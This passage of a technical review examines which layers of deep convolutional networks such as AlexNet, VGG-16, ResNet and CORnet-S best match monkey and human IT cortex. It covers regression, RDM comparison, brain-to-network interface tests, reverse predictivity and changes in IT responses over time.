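The best match to IT is in the last three blocks. The best match to V4 is the third block when the network is trained with contrastive learning alone, and the fourth when the position task is added. IT therefore matches a later part of the network than V4 does, even though the network was trained without category labels. Exactly which block scores highest means little, though, because in the network without the position task, the fifth block is only 0.003 below the best one, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the scores.

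The position task raised the IT score at every weight the researchers tried. It usually improved object recognition too, which could explain the higher IT score. At the largest weight, however, recognition was slightly worse than without the task (81.9% against 82.6%), but the IT score was still slightly higher (0.482 against 0.477). This is modest evidence that learning about position makes a network more like IT, apart from any improvement in recognition.

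The best layer can also depend on which part of the IT response researchers use. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026), early predictions of IT activity from V4 resembled early layers of a ResNet-18, while later predictions resembled late layers.

### The penultimate layer in 64 networks

The largest comparison covers 16,860 layers from 64 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-201. Harada and Sakai (2023) made it as part of a study of which layers help predict whether people will remember a picture, *Feature representations useful for predicting image memorability*. They computed the Brain-Score match of every layer with at least 24 units.

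As networks became more accurate, their best layer tended to match IT better (rank correlation between accuracy and match of 0.57), while their penultimate layer tended to match IT worse (−0.39). The gap between the two layers therefore tends to grow with accuracy. A researcher who tests only the penultimate layer could conclude that better classifiers are worse models of IT, while one who searches all the layers could conclude the opposite from the same networks and recordings.

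Harada and Sakai suggest that networks form an IT-like representation in their middle layers, and that later layers combine its features to recognise objects. The results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one. The penultimate layer is fully connected in AlexNet and VGG-16, which are among the less accurate networks, but it is a spatial average in most of the accurate ones. Some of the decline may therefore come from the averaging rather than from accuracy itself. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks of different accuracy that all end in the same way.

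Across all the layers, the ones that predicted memorability better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.21 for V4. The match to IT is thus related to something other than object categories, although later layers may simply predict both memorability and IT better.

### Relative position and total depth in human fMRI

"Deeper" can mean a later layer within one network or a network with more layers, and the two have different effects. The clearest evidence comes from a human fMRI study in which Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks of 8 to 201 layers with 24 people's responses to 62 images of faces, objects and places. They divided each layer's number by the network's total number of layers to put the networks on one scale, with the output at 1.

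| | Average position of the peak for human IT | Average position of the peak for human V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, no fitting | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Trained networks, features reweighted to fit the area | 0.70 | 0.48 |

When RDMs are compared without fitting, the best-matching layer for IT is no later than the one for V1. The expected order appears only after reweighting, so in these data the relative strength of a layer's features obscures which area the layer resembles. A position of 0.70 lies roughly between the fifth and sixth layers of AlexNet, and near the eleventh layer of VGG-16, the first in its last group of convolutional layers. But 0.70 is an average over nine networks, and AlexNet's best layers for human IT in the earlier comparison were fc6 and fc7.

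Total depth made no detectable difference. When all of a network's layers were combined, the correlation between its number of layers and its match to human IT was 0.20 after reweighting and −0.07 without it. Neither correlation was significant, but a sample of only nine networks could have missed a moderate relation. *Architecture matters*, an earlier comparison of four networks by Storrs, Mehrer and colleagues, found that the 22-layer GoogLeNet matched human IT best and that ResNet-50 did much worse. In the later study, after reweighting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than people did. The disadvantage of some designs may therefore lie mostly in the proportions of their features.

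### The brain hierarchy score

In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network's layers follow the same order as the brain's visual areas. They used fMRI from three people viewing 1,250 photographs. They predicted each network unit's responses from activity in each of V1, V2, V3, V4 and a higher region that combines several object-responsive areas. They then assigned each unit to the area that predicted it best, and calculated the rank correlation between the units' layers and their assigned areas. The brain hierarchy score is the average of this correlation and a similar one calculated by assigning voxels to layers.

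AlexNet scored 0.42 and ResNet-152 only 0.14. Across 29 networks, the score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.73. The score measures the order of all the layers, so a low score doesn't mean that an accurate network has no layer resembling IT. Nonaka and colleagues found that the middle layers of ResNets alternate between resembling V1 and V3, so a ResNet can score poorly regardless of which layer best matches IT.

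However, the design of a network's final layers does seem to matter. In networks with hidden fully connected layers, the late layers corresponded to higher visual areas, while in networks without them, the layers before the output mostly reached only a middle stage of the visual hierarchy. To test this, Nonaka and colleagues trained versions of AlexNet with zero to five hidden fully connected layers, and the versions with more of them tended to predict the higher areas better. They also gradually widened the filters of the last convolutional layer, from 1 × 1 until each unit covered the whole grid. As the filters widened, the units came to resemble higher areas more, with some fluctuation.

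A spatial average covers the whole grid too, but it weights every position equally. Nonaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which ResNet-50's averaging removed much of the information about shape, while AlexNet's fully connected layers kept more of it. Their own analysis leaves out the averaged layer, so it does not show how closely that layer resembles the higher areas.

Comparing ready-made networks can be a misleading way to judge the effect of depth. Among the 29 networks, deeper ones tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.47. But when the researchers added convolutional layers to a single design, taking it from 8 layers to 52, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Most of the very deep ready-made networks have skip connections, which could explain their low scores.

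### CORnet-S and areas assigned in advance

Kubilius and colleagues took a different approach and built a network, CORnet-S, with a designated IT layer. It has four parts, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, followed by a linear classifier. The V2, V4 and IT parts are recurrent, meaning each processes its own output again before passing it on. The V4 part runs four times and the other two run twice. CORnet-S has an ImageNet accuracy of 73.1%, and its longest path has 15 convolutional and fully connected layers.

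Like a ResNet, CORnet-S averages each filter's responses over the grid before classification. Its designers matched IT to the last stage that still has a grid, rather than to the averaged responses, which are strictly the penultimate layer.

The designated part scored 0.600 on the IT recordings. Kubilius and colleagues searched for the best layer in each of the other networks, and the highest score among those was 0.606, from DenseNet-169. Fixing the layer in advance therefore lowered the score only slightly. However, the score was not a completely independent prediction, because the network was partly fitted to the benchmark. Kubilius and colleagues tested hundreds of designs, chose the number of repetitions by their scores, and stopped training at the point where the overall Brain-Score was highest. They also used the best time step for each area.

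### Are more accurate networks worse models of IT?

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) argue in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that networks have become worse models of IT as they have become more accurate. On three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, the more accurate of 104 networks tended to predict IT less well. They then tested 135 networks on recordings of about 95 neurons in all, from two face patches in one monkey and one in another. Each monkey looked at different points of 14 photographs, so the recordings show which parts of a picture drove each neuron. Again, the more accurate networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of a very accurate ResNet responded strongly to the background.

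Linsley and colleagues tried every layer of each network and kept the best, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the decline. Training without labels made no difference. Six networks trained to rely on the parts of a picture that people find informative predicted the neurons better than any of the others. Their designs included VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which suggests that training matters more than architecture here. The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of photographs, all tested in face patches.

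Other comparisons give different answers. The table shows the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the match to the brain in the studies by Harada and Sakai (64 networks), Nonaka and colleagues (29) and Storrs and colleagues (9):

| Networks | Brain data | Comparison | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Monkey IT | Regression, best layer | 0.57 |
| 64 | Monkey IT | Regression, penultimate layer | −0.39 |
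| 29 | Human higher visual cortex, fMRI | Regression | 0.68 |
| 29 | Human higher visual cortex, fMRI | RDMs | −0.57 |
| 9 | Human IT, fMRI | RDMs, features reweighted | 0.32 (not significant) |
| 9 | Human IT, fMRI | RDMs, no reweighting within layers | −0.38 (not significant) |

A network's accuracy correlates positively with its match to IT when the method can reweight features and is not confined to the penultimate layer. The correlation is negative for the penultimate layer and for representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) without reweighting. Qian and colleagues' correlation of −0.70 also came from penultimate layers. Plausibly, accurate networks have more of the features needed to predict IT, but in less suitable proportions and not in the penultimate layer. Nonaka and colleagues, who found both positive and negative correlations in the same fMRI data, say the reason is still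 unclear.

This reading does not explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, since they used regression and the best layer. Differences in the range of network accuracy may explain part of the conflict. Kubilius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between accuracy and the overall Brain-Score for networks below 70% accuracy, and no significant correlation above it. A sample with many weak networks will therefore show the score rising with accuracy, while a sample of strong ones can show a plateau or a fall. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that more accurate networks tended to have higher Brain-Scores, with a weaker correlation from about 70% accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* found that the neural match levels off with scale. Neither of these last two results supports a general decline or suggests that a still more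 accurate classifier would be a much better model of IT.

The differences in IT score are also small, and even a decline that is consistent over many networks can amount to only a few hundredths. *System identification of neural systems* reports that the IT scores of trained networks with very different designs had a standard deviation of only 0.016. In the scores from Kubilius and colleagues, AlexNet, with an accuracy of 57.7%, reached 0.589, and PNASNet, with 82.9%, reached 0.590.

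Such small leads are poor evidence about architecture. *System identification of neural systems* tested this by replacing the brain with a network of known design and scoring several candidates against it by regression. The candidate with the same design as the target, trained from different starting weights, usually scored highest, but for several layers another design scored higher. For some layers of ResNet-18, which has no recurrence, the best match was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. The simulated recordings had no noise and covered 3,000 units per layer, so real recordings should make the identification harder.

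### When the best layer misleads

Searching for the best layer has its own problems, especially when the layers differ in size. For example, in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared a small network with fMRI from three people, using RDMs of 720 images. The network had three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and one version had random weights.

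In the untrained network, V1 correlated more strongly with the first fully connected layer (0.102) than with the first convolutional layer (0.053), where one would expect the best match. A search for the best layer would therefore place V1 near the end of a network that had learned nothing. Leutenegger suggests that the 512 units of the fully connected layer compress the image in a way that happens to correlate with V1, and he recommends fixing the layers in advance when their sizes differ. However, he had also averaged the convolutional responses over the grid, which removed most of the information about position, so the layers differed in more than size.

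The example is more a caution than a finding about IT, because all the IT correlations in the main comparison were between 0.004 and 0.009, too low to tell the networks apart. Leutenegger has also added a note that the paper's main finding, that the untrained network matches V1 better than a trained one, depends on choices such as whether the units are standardised. He did not recheck the comparison of layers.

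Brain-Score reduces the effect of layer size by cutting large layers to 1,000 components. Kubilius and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of units in a network's best layer and its IT score. They compared different networks, however, so size could still affect which layer scores best within a network. Storrs and colleagues reduced every layer to 100 components because their layers ranged from 1,000 units to over a million. This raised the average correlation with human IT by about a quarter even before any reweighting, so the reduction itself can change a layer's score.

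A network with more layers also has more chances of a high score by luck. If all its layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of 8 scores would exceed the true value by about 1.4 standard errors on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5. With a standard error of 0.003, similar to the uncertainty in the ResNet-18 scores, those overestimates would be 0.004 and 0.008. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real overestimate is smaller. It hardly affects a network's score, but where the curve is as flat as in ResNet-18, errors of this size can easily determine which layer scores highest. Choosing the layer on one set of images and scoring it on another, as Mehta and Bonner did, removes the overestimate from the score but does not make the position of the peak any more certain.

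## Inserting brain activity into a network and predicting units from neurons

A layer can predict a neuron's responses without playing the neuron's role in recognition. Suppose half of the variance in a neuron's responses comes from the image's brightness and a tenth from the object's category. A layer that tracks only brightness would explain 50% of the variance, and one that tracks only category would explain 10%. Regression would rank the brightness layer far higher, although that layer contains nothing that would help to name the object.

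Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, raise this objection to all methods that measure shared variance. They propose a stricter test, in which activity recorded from a brain area replaces a layer's own activity. If the layer corresponds to that area, the rest of the network should still recognise the object.

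### Running VGG-16 on recorded activity

For each combination of a brain area and a layer, the test has four steps:

1. Show the network the same images that the people or monkeys saw, and record the layer's responses, x.
2. Using seven-eighths of the images, fit a linear map M that predicts x from the brain responses r.
3. For each remaining image, put Mr in place of the layer's responses and run the later layers, without giving the network the image.
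4. Score the network's output, and repeat with a different eighth until every image has had its turn.

Sexton and Love trained a version of VGG-16 that takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. They used two sets of human fMRI data, one with 1,916 images from 958 ImageNet categories and the other with 1,200 images from 150 categories. For both, they scored how well the network's output separated the correct categories. Their third dataset was the MIT recordings from V4 and IT. The objects in those pictures do not correspond neatly to ImageNet categories, so for this dataset they measured how much the output differed from the network's normal output for the same picture.

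In the human data, activity from every area, including V1, worked best when inserted at a late layer. The same was true of V4 and IT in the monkeys. When Sexton and Love ran a standard regression on the same monkey recordings, they got the usual order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT. The two methods therefore give different results for V4 even with the same network and recordings.

The trained network contributed a lot to this success. Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the fMRI responses performed at chance, because they had only two or eight images per category to learn from. The linear map also worked for categories that Sexton and Love had not used to fit it.

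They conclude that all these areas contain information about object category, even if most of the activity in V1 and V4 reflects simpler properties. They suggest that IT sends this information back to the earlier areas.

### Whether late layers are easier targets

A map from brain activity to a layer always makes errors, and errors in an early layer could grow because more processing follows. To test this, Sexton and Love added random noise to one layer at a time, with a standard deviation four times each unit's own. Noise added to the layer just before the last convolutional layer disturbed that last layer much more than noise added earlier, so the network tends to remove random noise as processing continues.

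Independent noise partly cancels when a unit sums over many others, but a linear map's errors are correlated across units and may not cancel. For example, a map that misses the fine edges in a picture makes related errors in many units at once.

As a second control, Sexton and Love replaced the brain data with 1,200 principal components of the image pixels. The network then performed best when they inserted the data at the earliest layers, so the method does not always favour late ones. But pixels are free of noise, whereas each fMRI response came from a single presentation and was therefore noisy. Sexton and Love reply that poor recordings could not establish a match with an early layer. That is a fair standard for claiming a match, but V1's failure at early layers may still reflect the recordings rather than V1 itself.

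The number of recorded sites also matters. With 168 IT sites, the activity inserted into any layer can vary in at most 168 dimensions. The first convolutional layer of this VGG-16 has 262,144 units, and the later layers depend on much of the detail in their activity. Near the output, a few dimensions that separate the categories may be enough.

The score also depends only on the network's output categories. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, instead tested individual properties, such as animacy, on the fMRI data with 150 categories. He estimated how changing a property alters the brain responses and a layer's responses, then checked whether a linear map turns one change into the other. On his scale, 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. Animacy scored 0.39 overall, with the best agreement between higher visual areas and deep layers. For simple visual properties, agreement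 was best between early areas and shallow layers. The usual order therefore reappears in these data when the test includes simple properties.

The interface test can hardly separate the penultimate layer from the last. Before the softmax, the category scores are s = Wx + b, where x is now the response of fc7. If Mr is the least-squares prediction of x, including a constant, then the least-squares prediction of s is

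ŝ = W(Mr) + b

The network computes exactly this when Mr replaces fc7's responses. Inserting brain activity at fc7 therefore gives the same scores as predicting fc8 directly, apart from small differences in how the experimenter fits the map.

For IT, the test supports a late layer, as most earlier results do. Unlike earlier results, it also matches V1 and V4 best to late layers, so success at a late layer is not evidence that the layer corresponds to IT in particular.

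### Predicting units from neurons

Sexton and Love mapped brain activity to the network, the opposite direction from the usual regression. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also worked in this direction, measuring how well the responses of macaque IT neurons predict each unit of a network. They called this score reverse predictivity. The usual score, for how well units predict neurons, is forward predictivity.

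A layer can do well forwards and badly backwards if it contains everything the neurons respond to and much else besides. Suppose IT has two neurons, one for shape and one for position, and four properties of the pictures vary independently:

| Layer | What its units respond to | Forward | Reverse | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shape, position, texture, background | 100% | 50% | 67% |
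| B | Shape plus position, shape minus position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | Shape, texture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Predicting neurons from a layer's units does not distinguish layer A from layer B. Predicting the units from neurons instead halves layer A's score, because the neurons cannot predict its texture and background units.

Muzellec and Kar found that networks that predict macaque IT neurons well, explaining about 50% of the variance in their responses, often contain units that the neurons cannot predict. Predictions between two monkeys, by contrast, were about equally good in both directions. Muzellec and Kar call the units that neurons can predict "common" and the others "unique". The common units are relevant to behaviour, and the distinction generalises across species.

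Some of the asymmetry could come from the number of predictors. Thousands of units are available to predict each neuron, but only a tiny sample of IT neurons is available to predict each unit. A unit may seem unpredictable because the electrodes missed the neurons that resemble it. Symmetry between monkeys does not rule this out if the experimenters recorded similar numbers of neurons in each.

Reverse predictivity, which measures how well neurons predict a network's units, could change which layer matches IT best. The last layer's units are weighted sums of fc7's, so with enough images the last layer cannot beat fc7 at predicting neurons, but it can beat fc7 in reverse. In the table, layer B has a higher reverse score than layer A even though B's units are weighted sums of A's. The last layer could likewise score higher than fc7 if it discards mainly information that IT lacks. It could also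 score lower, because IT carries position information that the last layer tends to discard, and the last layer's class scores might emphasise features that IT does not share.

### The bidirectional study of August 2026

Kostousov and colleagues combined the two directions using an index from Muzellec and Kar:

bidirectional predictivity = 2FR / (F + R)

Here F and R are the forward and reverse explained variance. This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, scores of 60% and 12% have an ordinary average of 36% but a harmonic mean of 20%.

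They trained ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, without category labels, and tested it on the MIT recordings from IT. They used layer4.0.bn1, a normalisation step in the first of the three blocks in the network's last stage. They chose this block because Muzellec and Kar had found the strongest forward predictivity there. It comes before the network's final block and its penultimate layer.

Kostousov and colleagues then tried to make the layer's units easier to predict. In many populations, the variance along the i-th main direction of variation falls off roughly as

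λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

A larger exponent α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. Training included a penalty for departing from a chosen α. In the models with the highest exponents, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and bidirectional predictivity rose from about 20% to 31%.

The gain in the index came with a drop in forward predictivity, the usual measure. Kostousov and colleagues call the drop modest, but if their averages combine as in the formula, it was substantial, from roughly half the variance or more to about a third.

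A layer can be easier to predict without being more like IT, because units that vary in fewer dimensions are often easier to predict, even when the layer has lost some of what IT represents. Reverse predictivity kept rising as the exponent increased past about 1, the value earlier work estimated for visual cortex, so a closer match to the cortex's exponent does not explain the gain.

The study shows that training can change how good a match looks, but it tested only one layer, so it does not help choose between layers. A fair test of whether the index can help with that choice would compute predictions in both directions at every layer of the same network.

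### Another brain as the standard

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes using another animal's brain as the standard for models, instead of a noise ceiling. The experimenter chooses a measure and computes two sets of scores, one between each pair of animals and the other between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's scores are not systematically worse. A model of a whole organism must also match its behaviour.

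The statistical condition means little with two monkeys. If each comparison gives one score, there are two scores between the monkeys, one in each direction, and two between the model and the monkeys. Both of the model's scores would be the lowest by chance one time in six, so a rank test can never reach the usual 5% level. Only the comparison of typical scores is then informative.

On the MIT recordings from IT, models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. They can do this while leaving around half of the explainable variance unexplained, because one monkey's recorded sites also predict another's imperfectly. The paper concludes that this benchmark is close to saturated and that the field needs harder ones.

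A common objection is that this standard is too lenient. Small samples of neurons and images make two brains look less alike than they are, so a mediocre model can pass. The paper acknowledges this but treats it as a reason to collect better data. It adds that a model might even score higher than a single brain by resembling the average of many brains.

For a given measure and set of recordings, the standard is the same for every layer, so it affects how good a match looks but not which layer ranks first. It can also show that one layer's higher score is not very meaningful. If fc6 and fc7 both predict a monkey's IT as well as another monkey does, there is little reason in the data to prefer either layer.

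*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to relations between areas. Suppose one person's IT predicts another person's IT with a score of 0.5, their V4 with 0.4 and their V1 with 0.1. A layer that predicts all three areas with a score of 0.5 matches the human score for IT but has the wrong pattern across areas.

Höfling and colleagues tested 47 networks with fMRI from ten people who watched short videos. With regression, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every brain area. But when the researchers compared patterns across areas, mainly using RDMs, every network resembled people less than people resembled one another.

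This criterion could change the choice of layer, because two layers with equal scores for IT can have different patterns. Höfling and colleagues chose the layer with the best ordinary score for each area before examining its pattern, so they did not test whether the criterion would change the choice.

### Maps that align one animal's brain with another's

Comparing animals with each other can also help researchers choose which maps to allow between a layer and IT. Regression can predict a neuron from any weighted sum of units, while one-to-one matching requires a separate unit for each neuron. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest set of maps that still aligns the same brain area in different animals as accurately as possible. Because these maps must work from any animal to any other, a model must map accurately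 in both directions, from units to neurons and from neurons to units.

To compare candidate sets of maps, they asked how accurately each predicts the same area in another subject and how well it separates different areas:

specificity = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different subjects, and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, specificity is 0.6. A very strict method might give an a of 0.7 and a b of 0.9, which lowers specificity to 0.22 because the same area looks different in each subject.

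Thobani and colleagues first tested copies of an AlexNet-style network that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. The network used a smooth version of the rectifier. A linear map aligned the copies well at every layer before the rectifier, but only moderately well after it, especially in the intermediate layers. They therefore tried a map that undoes the smooth rectifier, applies a linear map and then applies the rectifier again. This map predicted the other copies much better and separated the layers better.

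An approximate version of this map gave the best predictions between mice. Between people, ridge regression best predicted fMRI responses to photographs, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the rectifier. Soft matching, a relaxed form of one-to-one matching, gave the worst predictions between subjects in all three populations.

Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, which are also trained to make nearby units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in cortex. In the human data, regression from the networks to the brain barely distinguished between them, but regression from the brain to the networks strongly favoured certain topographic ones. It is not yet known how the sampling of neurons affects regression from the brain to the networks.

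This approach could change which layer appears to match IT best. If the rectifier affects real neurons as it affects the simulated ones, linear regression may especially underrate intermediate layers. But Thobani and colleagues did not test macaque IT, so there is no new ranking of layers to replace the usual one. Their results in humans give some support to the usual regression, provided that experimenters also run it in reverse.

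### Which dimensions of the response a layer recovers

Two layers can explain the same share of a brain area's variance but correctly predict different parts of its response. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a method to detect this. They split repeated fMRI responses to the same images into two halves and predicted one half from the other. They used the directions that these predictions recover most consistently as the reference, and gave each a weight, ω, for its consistency.

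They then predicted the same responses from a network or another person's brain. The predictions span a set of directions, Q, in the space of the brain area's responses. The coverage of a reference direction u is

coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

Coverage is 1 if u lies within the predicted directions and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. For example, suppose the first reference direction has a weight of 0.7 and a coverage of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and lies at 60 degrees to the predicted directions, which gives it a coverage of 0.25. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775.

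Nakamura and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained copies, using 515 photographs that eight people had seen several times. Predictions from other people's brains covered 0.96 of the first reference direction and a weighted average of 0.87 of the first ten. Training made a difference that prediction accuracy did not reflect. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and its untrained copy had prediction accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 21 of these, the trained network covered the reference better, and the gap was larger than the gap between nearly all pairs of equally accurate brains.

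Coverage shows that the predictions can vary along a direction, but not how accurate they are along it, so Nakamura and colleagues report it alongside prediction accuracy.

The method could help break ties, such as the one between fc6 and fc7, if only one of the tied layers recovers directions that other monkeys' brains also recover. So far it has only changed how good some matches look. Nakamura and colleagues chose the layers in advance and studied areas from V1 to V4, not IT.

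## Early and late IT responses matched to different layers

Most of the comparisons so far reduce an IT neuron's response to one number per image, its average firing rate over a fixed window. Yamins and colleagues averaged from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues from 71 to 211. Brain-Score uses the same window as Yamins and colleagues because, as Kubilius and colleagues explain, most of the information about category arrives then. As Tripp notes, static networks have no response dynamics, so AlexNet and VGG-16 also give one number per unit for each image.

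Looking for a single best layer makes sense if IT's pattern of activity stays the same as it grows and fades. But if the pattern changes during the response, averaging over time mixes several patterns, and the layer that best matches the average may not be the best match for any of them.

The pattern of neural responses changes over time even when the image stays still. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, review recordings in which early IT responses separated faces from other things, while later activity carried information about whose face it was. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo, in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found that about 30 milliseconds after the first response to a face, neurons in intermediate areas began to respond less to typical arrangements of their preferred face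 parts.

### Images that IT takes longer to solve

In 2019, researchers in James DiCarlo's laboratory looked for images that monkeys recognise but feedforward networks, which process an image in a single pass, do not. Two monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object for 100 milliseconds each and chose which of two objects they had seen. Linear classifiers trained on AlexNet's fc7 did the same task. The researchers scored both with d′, a measure of accuracy that is zero at chance. The monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's on 266 "challenge" images and within 0.4 of it on 149 "control" images.

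The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in IT and trained a separate linear classifier on each 10-millisecond slice of the response. They defined an image's object solution time as the moment when the classifiers matched the monkeys' accuracy on that image. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

IT began to respond to both kinds of image at practically the same time, so the 30-millisecond delay was not due to a late signal from the eye. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the researchers equalised simple properties such as contrast. It also appeared when the monkeys looked at the images without doing a task, and in two monkeys that had never learned the task.

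The monkeys' behaviour also suggests that the later activity matters. When a scrambled picture replaced the image after 67 milliseconds, the monkeys did worse on challenge images than on control images, by 0.81 in d′. This gap disappeared when the scrambled picture came after 267 milliseconds.

### Network predictions of early and late responses

The same researchers used regression to predict the IT responses from the activations of several networks, fitting new weights for each time slice. One of the networks was CORnet, which makes five recurrent passes and is a forerunner of CORnet-S.

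| Network | Early IT response | Late IT response |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fc7 | 44.3% of explainable variance at 90–110 ms | Under 20% at 150–200 ms |
| Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | – | 5.8 percentage points more than three eight-layer networks, at 150–250 ms |
| CORnet | First passes predict best at 70–100 ms | Later passes predict best at 170–200 ms, and better than the eight-layer networks |

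Noise does not explain AlexNet's decline, because the scores correct for it and the late responses were still quite reliable. The choice of images may explain part of the decline, because the researchers included only images that IT had not yet solved at each moment, so the later scores come from fewer and harder images. But when they analysed challenge images separately from the others, predictions became worse for both groups, and the drop was larger for challenge images.

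These results show that fc7 is a poor model of late IT responses, but another AlexNet layer might be better. The researchers used fc7 throughout for AlexNet, and in the deeper networks they used the layer whose successes and failures were most like the monkeys'. Kubilius and colleagues also used a single layer from each network, chosen by its score from 70 to 170 milliseconds, to predict responses at both 90–110 and 190–210 milliseconds. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the late responses better, but not the early ones.

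That result conflicts with the evidence that more accurate networks are worse models of IT. Linsley and colleagues found this pattern in each of several windows between 90 and 250 milliseconds, so their choice of window does not explain the conflict.

### Two phases of signals from V4

*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* provides more direct evidence that the best-matching layer changes with time. Two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories for 250 milliseconds each, while electrode arrays recorded from V1, V4 and IT simultaneously. The main analyses use local field potentials, which are slow voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells near an electrode. They were less noisy than spikes in these recordings.

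The researchers asked when V4 activity helps to predict IT activity a little later. For each time t and delay d, they fitted two linear models, where A, B and C are tables of weights:

IT(t) = A × IT(t − d)

IT(t) = B × IT(t − d) + C × V4(t − d)

The first model predicts IT activity from earlier IT activity, and the second adds V4 activity as a predictor. The gain in explained variance measures how much V4 improves the prediction beyond what earlier IT activity provides. Without the first model as a baseline, V4 could appear to predict current IT activity just because IT activity had changed little since an earlier moment.

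The gain had two peaks. At the early peak, V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74 milliseconds. At the later, broader peak, V4 activity at 80 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 120 milliseconds. Both peaks appeared at every IT array, and the weights from V4 were quite different between the two peaks.

The early and late predictions also had different geometries. The RDMs of the early predictions were similar across the IT arrays, as were those of the late predictions, but early and late RDMs differed even for the same array. None of 10,000 random rearrangements of the data produced a division this clear. The early models explained more of the unique variation in IT's actual RDMs from 56 to 96 milliseconds, and the late models explained more from 106 to 152 milliseconds.

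The researchers then compared these predictions with every convolutional and fully connected layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The early predictions correlated best with early layers, and the late predictions correlated more with later ones. In both monkeys, recorded IT activity also matched early layers briefly at first, then matched later layers better. Both spiking activity and field potentials showed this pattern. The spiking result matters because field potentials can partly reflect the input to an area rather than its output.

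A late layer can be the best match for late responses and still predict them poorly. The result is therefore compatible with the decline of fc7 in the 2019 experiment, which measured how much of the response one layer explains rather than which layer explains the most.

The researchers also tested how much the usual average loses by decoding the category of each photograph from IT activity. With 100 categories, chance is 1%. These are the results for one monkey:

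| Activity given to the decoder | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single 10 ms slice | Linear | 23.5% |
| Average from 70 to 170 ms | Linear | 24.6% |
| Average from 70 to 170 ms | Recurrent network | 25.4% |
| 20 slices from 50 to 240 ms, in random order during training | Recurrent network | 30.0% |
| 20 slices from 50 to 240 ms, in order | Recurrent network | 42.5% |

The recurrent decoder did barely better than the linear one when both had only the average, so its greater flexibility does not explain the jump to 42.5%. Nor does the longer period that the ordered slices cover, because the same slices in random order gave only 30%. Much of the category information therefore lies in how activity changes over time. The researchers conclude that even the first 100 milliseconds or so of processing is not a single sweep that ends in a stable IT pattern. They note that their V4 models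 are correlational and do not show what causes the change.

### Recurrent processing or two readouts of V4

One explanation is that V4 contains simple and complex information at once, and that IT reads out first one and then the other. The linear models give this some support, because they show that V4 carried both kinds of information simultaneously. When the researchers applied both sets of weights to V4 activity throughout the response, the early weights' predictions still resembled the early layers at late times, while the late weights' predictions were more like the later layers.

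But the wiring between V4 and IT does not change within 50 milliseconds, so something else must determine which signal dominates. The mechanism could be purely feedforward, for example if a fast route carries simple information to IT and a slower one carries complex information. It could also be recurrent, if IT neurons suppress one another's first responses or other areas send signals back. A linear model that predicts IT from V4 would look much the same in either case.

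The best evidence for recurrence comes from somewhat later responses. Dunnhofer and colleagues describe an experiment that temporarily inactivated the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which sends signals to IT. The early IT response was largely unaffected, but the late response became weaker. Decoding from IT also became worse, mainly for images that normally become decodable at about 150 to 180 milliseconds. This shows that signals from outside the ventral stream help cause the late response. However, the change from early to late layers is already under way by 120 milliseconds, so prefrontal feedback may not be its cause.

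Recurrence within IT could act sooner. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects while recording from the face patches ML and AM. They described each image by 60 features from AlexNet's fc6 and found each neuron's preferred direction among those features, once for objects and once for faces. From 50 to 100 milliseconds, the two directions were similar. The direction for faces then reversed along the main features in 62% of ML neurons, while the direction for objects stayed the same.

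The reversal came later in AM, so feedback from AM cannot have caused it in ML. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute it to recurrence within ML, although their argument does not exclude feedback from other areas.

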